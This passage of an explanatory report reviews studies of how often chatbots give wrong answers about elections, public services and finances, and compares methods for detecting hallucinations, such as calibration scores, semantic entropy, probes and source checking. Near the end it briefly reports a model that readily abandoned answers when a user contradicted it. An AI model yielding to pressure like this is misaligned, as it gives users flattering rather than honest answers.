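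Anthropic told the Post it had tested its models and strengthened their protections, and OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them. Google said AI Mode automatically checks claims against trusted data. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and Amazon said it had found the cause and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond. The Post has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

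Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed to their work with Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT had this information built in for US users by 20 October. Google's Richardson, in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced a similar use of official and Democracy Works data in search and Gemini. This data should help with rules like the one that had changed in Arizona. Schaul and Duncan found serious errors despite the partnerships, but no test described here compares answers to the same questions before and after a company added the data.

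### Why the error rates can't be ranked

According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but fewer than 36 percent contained a factual error.

At the other extreme, States United found no factual errors in the 402 responses it collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in three states in early 2026. In its first round the previous autumn, with 497 responses from six states, it found error rates of 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google.

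| Study | Answers counted | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Election answers | Accuracy, bias or sourcing | 90% |
| Forum AI | Election answers | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 900 in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 900 in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Guides that named a district | Wrong district | 22% |
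| Gardner | October sample on voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner | October sample on voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| States United | 402 in early 2026 | Factual error | 0% |

Changing only the definition of failure can more than double the failure rate, as it does for Forum AI and for de la Fuente and colleagues. The studies also used different questions, model versions and interfaces, and ran in different months. Finding the district for a street address is harder than giving the date of a primary, and a developer interface may lack election safeguards that the company's own app has.

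Similar failure rates can measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short on 36 percent of the English questions in June, and Claude was wrong or outdated on about a third of voting questions in October, but only the June figure includes incomplete answers.

One reason for States United's zero is that Google began replacing written answers to election questions with lists of links during the second round, and such lists contain almost nothing that could be false. All 79 responses from one of the three test conditions were lists of links. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement is more convincing, although the second round covered half as many states.

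Comparisons with older studies have the same problem. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had experts rate 130 responses from five models before the 2024 election. The experts judged just over half of the responses inaccurate and 40 percent harmful. Models have almost certainly improved since then, but the drop from about half to 13.9 percent doesn't measure that improvement.

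### Public services and money

Outside elections, some of the best evidence comes from CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark that the Open Data Institute, a research organisation, built to test how well models answer people's questions about British public services. Elena Simperl, the institute's director of research, pointed to "high levels of inconsistency" and called for answers that stay close to authoritative sources such as gov.uk, the British government's website. The institute found that models need to prioritise such sources over other information, especially when a user's prompt includes sample questions and answers for the model to follow. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites a reason such errors matter from the second International AI Safety Report: people tend to follow an automated system's bad advice because they miss signs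 of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than theirs.

A government's chatbot can also be wrong about that government's own rules. In 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for businesses had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

The consumer organisation Which? found similar mistakes about consumer rights. Copilot wrote, incorrectly, that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, but that rule applies to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents don't need. Which? also found a chatbot giving the wrong allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. Perplexity scored highest in its test and Meta AI lowest.

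Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the British company Saturn asked 18 models 121 financial questions, five times each, on subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. The 17 models still in use answered 43 percent correctly. Accuracy was 54 percent on the easiest questions and 12 percent on the hardest, which involved several interacting tax rules.

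Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so "wrong most of the time" is a misleading description of its result. If an answer needs ten such elements and the model has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, it passes about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At least 55 percent of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent of failures and outdated rules 2.3 percent, or about 3.5 and 1.3 percent of all answers.

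Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, so it gains if people distrust general chatbots. This is less likely to have skewed its comparison between models, because it graded them all by the same strict rule. Free models failed 63 percent of the time and paid ones 49 percent. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61 percent of the time, while the free Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 18 percent, so people who can't afford an adviser are likely to get the worst answers.

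Few comparable tests cover questions about companies, courts and universities. AA-Omniscience includes business and law, but it tests closed-book recall of specialised facts, so a good score is little evidence that a chatbot can correctly state this year's tuition fee or where to file a claim. Magesh and colleagues found that the legal research tools they tested presented an overruled case as current law.

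### Which errors are most common?

The errors in these studies fall into five kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented | ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. |
| Outdated | Five models gave Arizona's old deadline for confirming a signature. |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Google's AI Mode placed an address from Maryland's 4th congressional district in the 5th. |
| Wrong body | Claude presented candidates for Wyoming's treasurer and schools superintendent as rivals for the US Senate. |
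| Incomplete | ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89 percent of its answers about races for governor. |

One answer can contain several of these errors. AI Mode chose the wrong Maryland district, then wrote that Steny Hoyer was defending his seat there, although he had announced his retirement in January.

Incomplete answers are the most common kind of failure in both studies that give a full count. In the ten-state study they made up more than half of the failures in English and around three fifths in Spanish, and they made up most of the failures in Saturn's study. Part of this comes from the marking, because a tester who requires more of a full answer will mark more answers incomplete. States United's result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since a voter who asks who is running wants all the names. Most of its incomplete answers were about Arizona, which had at least nine candidates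 for governor and more still filing.

The most common type of false answer depends on the subject. In the ten-state study, outdated answers were as common as all other inaccuracies combined. In Saturn's study, invented rules were nearly three times as common as outdated ones. The difference may reflect the choice of states, since the researchers in the ten-state study looked for places where the rules had recently changed.

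Neither study counted wrong jurisdictions or wrong bodies separately. The Post's 22 percent is the only clear rate for wrong jurisdictions, and it comes from one difficult task. Wrong-body errors appear here only as examples, so these studies don't show how often chatbots confuse similar institutions.

Older reports describe the same kinds of error. Before the 2024 European elections, Democracy Reporting International found that chatbots regularly made up information about voting, including election dates. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* records an answer that gave the threshold for declaring donations to parties as £7,500, although it had risen to £11,180 in November 2023.

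### Where models did well

Chatbots were much better at rejecting false claims about elections than at explaining the rules. In the ten-state study, models refuted the false claim behind a leading question in 91 percent of English responses and 89 percent of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. A language model graded the responses, and analysts who checked 5 percent of the grades agreed with at least 92 percent of those they checked.

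The models did best on well-known claims of past fraud, which journalists had already checked many times. Asked about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models didn't refute the claim. A new rumour about one county's voting machines could be harder still, because a search might find no article that corrects it.

Claude also usually searched the web when it should. In Anthropic's tests on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent. Yet Sonnet 4.6 gave complete answers to only 64 percent of the English questions in the ten-state study. The prompts were different, but a model that nearly always searches can clearly still give many incomplete answers.

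The most useful thing the models did was mention the state's election website when asked for the nearest polling place. ChatGPT did so in 88 percent of its answers and Google's written summaries in all of them, compared with 34 and 50 percent on other voting questions. States United's explanation is that a chatbot doesn't have the user's address, so it has to refer them to the official lookup tool. A chatbot could also link to the official page for a registration deadline, even when it is confident of the date.

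## Can a false answer be detected without knowing the true one?

Someone who doesn't know who directs the Tarnholt institute can't mark the answer "Henrik Vass" wrong, but can look for signs that it is unreliable. The model may have given the name a low probability, or may give a different name when asked again. Its internal state may resemble the states in which it invents names. Evidence outside the model, such as a staff page, may also be available. Researchers have built detectors that use each of these signs, and each kind of detector misses errors that another can catch.

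### Getting a confidence out of a model

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of its exact wording. Long answers score low because they have more tokens, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Each wording may also score low when a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, such as that Marta Ellingsen directs the institute, but spreads it over a dozen ways of writing that answer.

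Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but the probabilities can still be so extreme that many answers get the same score, and a detector can't rank those answers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7 percent.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models answer a question, then showed them the question again with their own answer as the "proposed answer" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50 percent and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became fairly well calibrated, and showing the model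 several of its other attempts also helped on short answers. Models of every size were better at judging a smaller model's answers than their own.

P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which companies often restrict. A user can instead ask any chatbot to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. But the model produces that number by predicting tokens, like the rest of the reply, so the number may depend on how the user asks for it.

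### Does 98 percent mean 98 percent?

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, provides recent figures to try this on. Six models answered 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each, and the prompt asked for a confidence every time. These are the results for two of them when they had only the relevant documents:

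| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60–79% | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below 60% | 1 | 40.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

All of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers fall in one confidence bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is its mean stated confidence minus its accuracy, or 98.5 − 82.9 = 15.6 percentage points. Fable 5's ECE is 4.5 points, most of it from the 20 answers with stated confidence in the 80s. Those answers also contain 7 of its 13 errors, so checking only those 20 would find more than half of its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors are in the same bin as its correct answers, so a reader can't use the bins to choose which answers to check.

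The test is small, and Sánchez admits that the grader marked some right answers wrong, for example "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". These grading errors make every model look more overconfident than it is. When the models had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents, they stated a confidence for most of their wrong answers, and that confidence was at least 80 in 72 percent of those cases. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half.

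Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show. The AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can improve a lot on one of these two measures and hardly at all on the other. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. On trivia, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 and its ordinary version both got about 72 percent right. The reasoning model's ECE was 4.2 points, compared with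 12.9 for the ordinary version, but its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.77. Its stated confidence was much closer to its real accuracy but hardly better at picking out the errors. In the GLM family, the reasoning model did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.68.

Models' confidence became more accurate as they reasoned, and removing the parts of the reasoning where they considered alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse. Better calibration is a reason to use a reasoning model even for simple factual questions, where reasoning does little to improve accuracy.

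### The same model, calibrated and overconfident

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model that guessed and always stated 25 percent would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place with 0.103, about level with a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models didn't always beat older ones.

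Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are very different on Humanity's Last Exam, where its calibration was close to the worst its accuracy allowed. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article that lists figures from February 2026 by model, gives it 46 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 50. Scale Labs' results page for the test, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports this error as the root mean square gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that got 46 percent of its answers right and stated 100 percent confidence every time would have an error of about 54.

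The choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could submit only questions that several leading models failed, which favours questions that produce confident mistakes. Some answers in the key may also be wrong, in which case a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident. Still, one model on the page has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro and a calibration error of only 20, so overconfidence on these questions isn't inevitable. The most accurate model gets 55 percent right and has an error of 39, compared with about 45 if it were always certain.

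In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, but it resolved only 10 percent. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas an estimate of 10 percent for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. The result shows that a very capable model can badly misjudge its own limits, but it is little evidence about factual questions, because predicting success on an unsolved problem is a different task from recalling a date.

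### What post-training does to confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares five open models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all five, from 1.8 to 26.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.2 to 40.0 for Qwen3 8B. Accuracy fell in all five, by 9.7 points for Llama. If Llama's confidence had stayed the same, that fall would have raised its ECE by roughly 10 points rather than 24, so most of the increase came from higher confidence.

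Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of their models trained on human feedback. With two options, that setting lowers a probability of 99 percent to 86 percent without changing which option ranks first. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a repair through training. Reinforcement learning left a small Qwen3 model with an ECE of 13.5 points and an AUROC of 0.81. Training on example answers, including the model's own correct solutions, gave an ECE of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.88.

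A developer who can't retrain the model can measure its accuracy on questions with known answers and correct its confidence to match. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* fits a correction of this kind, after which the average ECE falls below 5 points on most of its tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test, such a correction would change "98 percent" to "83 percent" on nearly every answer, which would be accurate overall but would not show which answers were wrong.

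### Do the answers agree?

If a model has no stable answer to a question, asking again should produce a different one. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a reply, generates several more to the same prompt, and checks whether they support each sentence of the first. A sentence that the other replies contradict is probably a hallucination. The safeguard in the Nature experiment by Kalai and colleagues applied the same idea with only two answers.

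Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, turns the disagreement into a number in three steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question about ten times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers can vary.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning, using two-way entailment, so "1952" and "It opened in 1952" count as one answer. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group.
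3. The software computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln p

Here p is a group's share of the probability, which the standard version calculates from token probabilities. When those aren't available, p is the share of the ten answers that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

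Suppose ten answers about the Tarnholt institute's founding year fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Different sets of ten answers compare like this:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| 1952 five times, 1963 three times, 1948 twice | 1.03 |
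| 1952 ten times, in different words | 0 |
| 1911 ten times | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score, although 1952 is right and 1911 is the travel sites' mistake. Jonas Reuter's name, repeated ten times, would also score 0. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. They counted every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors, which the method can't detect, so it probably detects confabulations better than 0.79 suggests. Grouping answers can also go wrong. The method wrongly flagged a correct answer when some answers gave the exact day a television service launched and others gave only the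 year.

Semantic entropy can lose its advantage over token entropy on short answers, which leave less room for wording to vary. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored only the few words that answered each trivia question. For Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 and semantic entropy 0.91. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, they had 0.84 and 0.81. Sampling ten answers may therefore not improve detection when only one name or date matters and token probabilities are available.

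Long replies need extra steps because two good biographies may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they scored each claim by the entropy of the new answers and the original claim taken together. This method detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but it requires many more model calls.

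For long texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation. It sorts 25 replies to the original prompt by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. If all 25 replies contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, just as if all 25 had supported it. This version therefore misses claims that every reply contradicts, which SelfCheckGPT would flag.

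It is less clear how well disagreement among a model's answers reveals errors in reasoning models. According to the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, pretraining calibrates a model's spread of answers only if the model can tell from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. A long chain of reasoning can lead to an answer the model couldn't have predicted from the question, so the theory no longer guarantees that answers given 80 percent of the time are right 80 percent of the time.

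### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that takes the vectors inside a model as input and estimates the chance of an error. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It can run while the model writes and adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the vectors and a large set of labelled examples.

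Kadavath and colleagues trained an early detector of this general kind, though they adjusted the whole model along with the classifier. It uses only the question to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer (IK stands for "I know"). For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the detector to predict the share that were correct. After training on trivia, the detector had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but 0.61 when the model's task was to predict the last word of a story and 0.62 on school mathematics. Training on several other kinds of task raised the story score to 0.85. The "H-neurons" detector that Vaddi and Vaddi tested similarly lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

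Obeso and colleagues tried to detect invented names, dates and citations in long replies. They prompted models for detailed answers on people, court cases, science and other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for every name, date and reference and labelled each one as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on about 25,000 labelled replies to score every token. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The adapted probe also makes small changes to the model's own layers.

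| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies, a new subject | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics, a new kind of task | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These probes transferred well to new subjects, unlike the hidden-state classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tried, which averaged 0.69 and got worse on unfamiliar question sets. Training data may explain much of the difference, since that classifier had only 400 examples per question set. The form of the answer mattered more than the subject. On long replies, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long replies did nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones.

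A probe trained on one model could also assess another model's text, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Larger models' replies were harder to assess, perhaps because they contained true facts that the smaller monitoring model had not learned. That could be a problem for anyone using an open model to monitor a much stronger commercial one.

The probes are suited to flagging invented names, such as "Henrik Vass". They may miss "Pia Sandberg directs the river institute", which falsely links a real person to a real institute. Obeso and colleagues list such false relations as a limitation and don't consider the probes ready for practical use. When they stopped Llama from finishing SimpleQA answers that a probe flagged, achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

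### Checking against outside sources

A detector that checks answers against outside sources can catch even the errors a model makes every time. FActScore and LongFact's grader can be used this way, checking each claim in a reply. A current staff page, for example, would show that both Reuter and Vass are wrong answers.

Checking claims by search is slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and further calls to a language model. The method also depends on what the search finds. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists coverage as a main weakness, and coverage is thinnest for small institutions. If the search returns the travel sites that give the year as 1911, the checker will confirm that year.

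Checkers make mistakes even when the evidence is easy to find. To test their labelling, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6 percent of them, but it also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged names and dates.

### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning does. On long replies, the best probes caught about 70 percent of the invented names at a setting that also flagged 10 percent of the real ones. This is what that detector would do with 1,000 names:

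| False names | Caught | Missed | Real names flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 90 | 70 | 75% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 44% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12.5% |

With 300 false names, three flags in four are correct, but 90 errors get through. With 20, only 6 get through, but seven flags in eight are false alarms, and a reader would soon stop looking at them. The detector is the same in every row. In general,

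share of flags that are correct = (r × q) / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

where q is the share of names that are false, r the share of false names caught and f the share of real names flagged. When errors are rare, the (1 − q) term dominates.

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms, even if the detector works as well as before. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose 2 percent of the names are false and the detector still catches 70 percent of them. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about 1.4 percent of the real names.

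### Who can use which method

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few words | Those the model states confidently |
| Token probabilities, P(True) | Token probabilities | None, or one short prompt | Those the model finds probable |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | About ten answers and the comparisons | Those the model repeats |
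| Probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | Almost none after training | Real names in false relations |
| Outside sources | Search | Often many searches | Those that web pages repeat |

An ordinary user can ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, repeat the question in new conversations and look for a source. If a model gives one answer 50 percent of the time, a second 30 percent and a third 20 percent, two new conversations will disagree 62 percent of the time, and three will show some disagreement 84 percent of the time. The question should be neutral, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that models may adjust their confidence to agree with the user. A high percentage also doesn't mean the model will keep its answer when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated more confidence when it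 was right, yet was extremely susceptible to a user who contradicted it.

Checking an answer with a different company's chatbot helps less than it seems to. Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this tendency depended on the grading. In the ten-state election study, five of six models gave the same outdated deadline for Arizona.

A developer with API access can automate all of this and use questions with known answers to correct the model's stated confidence. At the 0.7 cents per short answer that Cen and colleagues paid, ten answers cost about 7 cents, not counting the cost of comparing them. If the company withholds token probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests having an open model compute them for the finished text, but these measure the open model's uncertainty rather than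 the original model's. To save on searches, a developer might look up only the answers that vary between samples. This would always miss the answer "Reuter", which doesn't vary, so facts that change still need a search.

Only a model's owner, or someone running an open model, can read its hidden states while it writes. Owners can train probes on these states, including on signals such as the known-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and can retrain the model to abstain or to state its confidence more accurately. They can also give developers token probabilities, which would let people who now have to pay for ten answers to check one use the cheapest of these checks instead.
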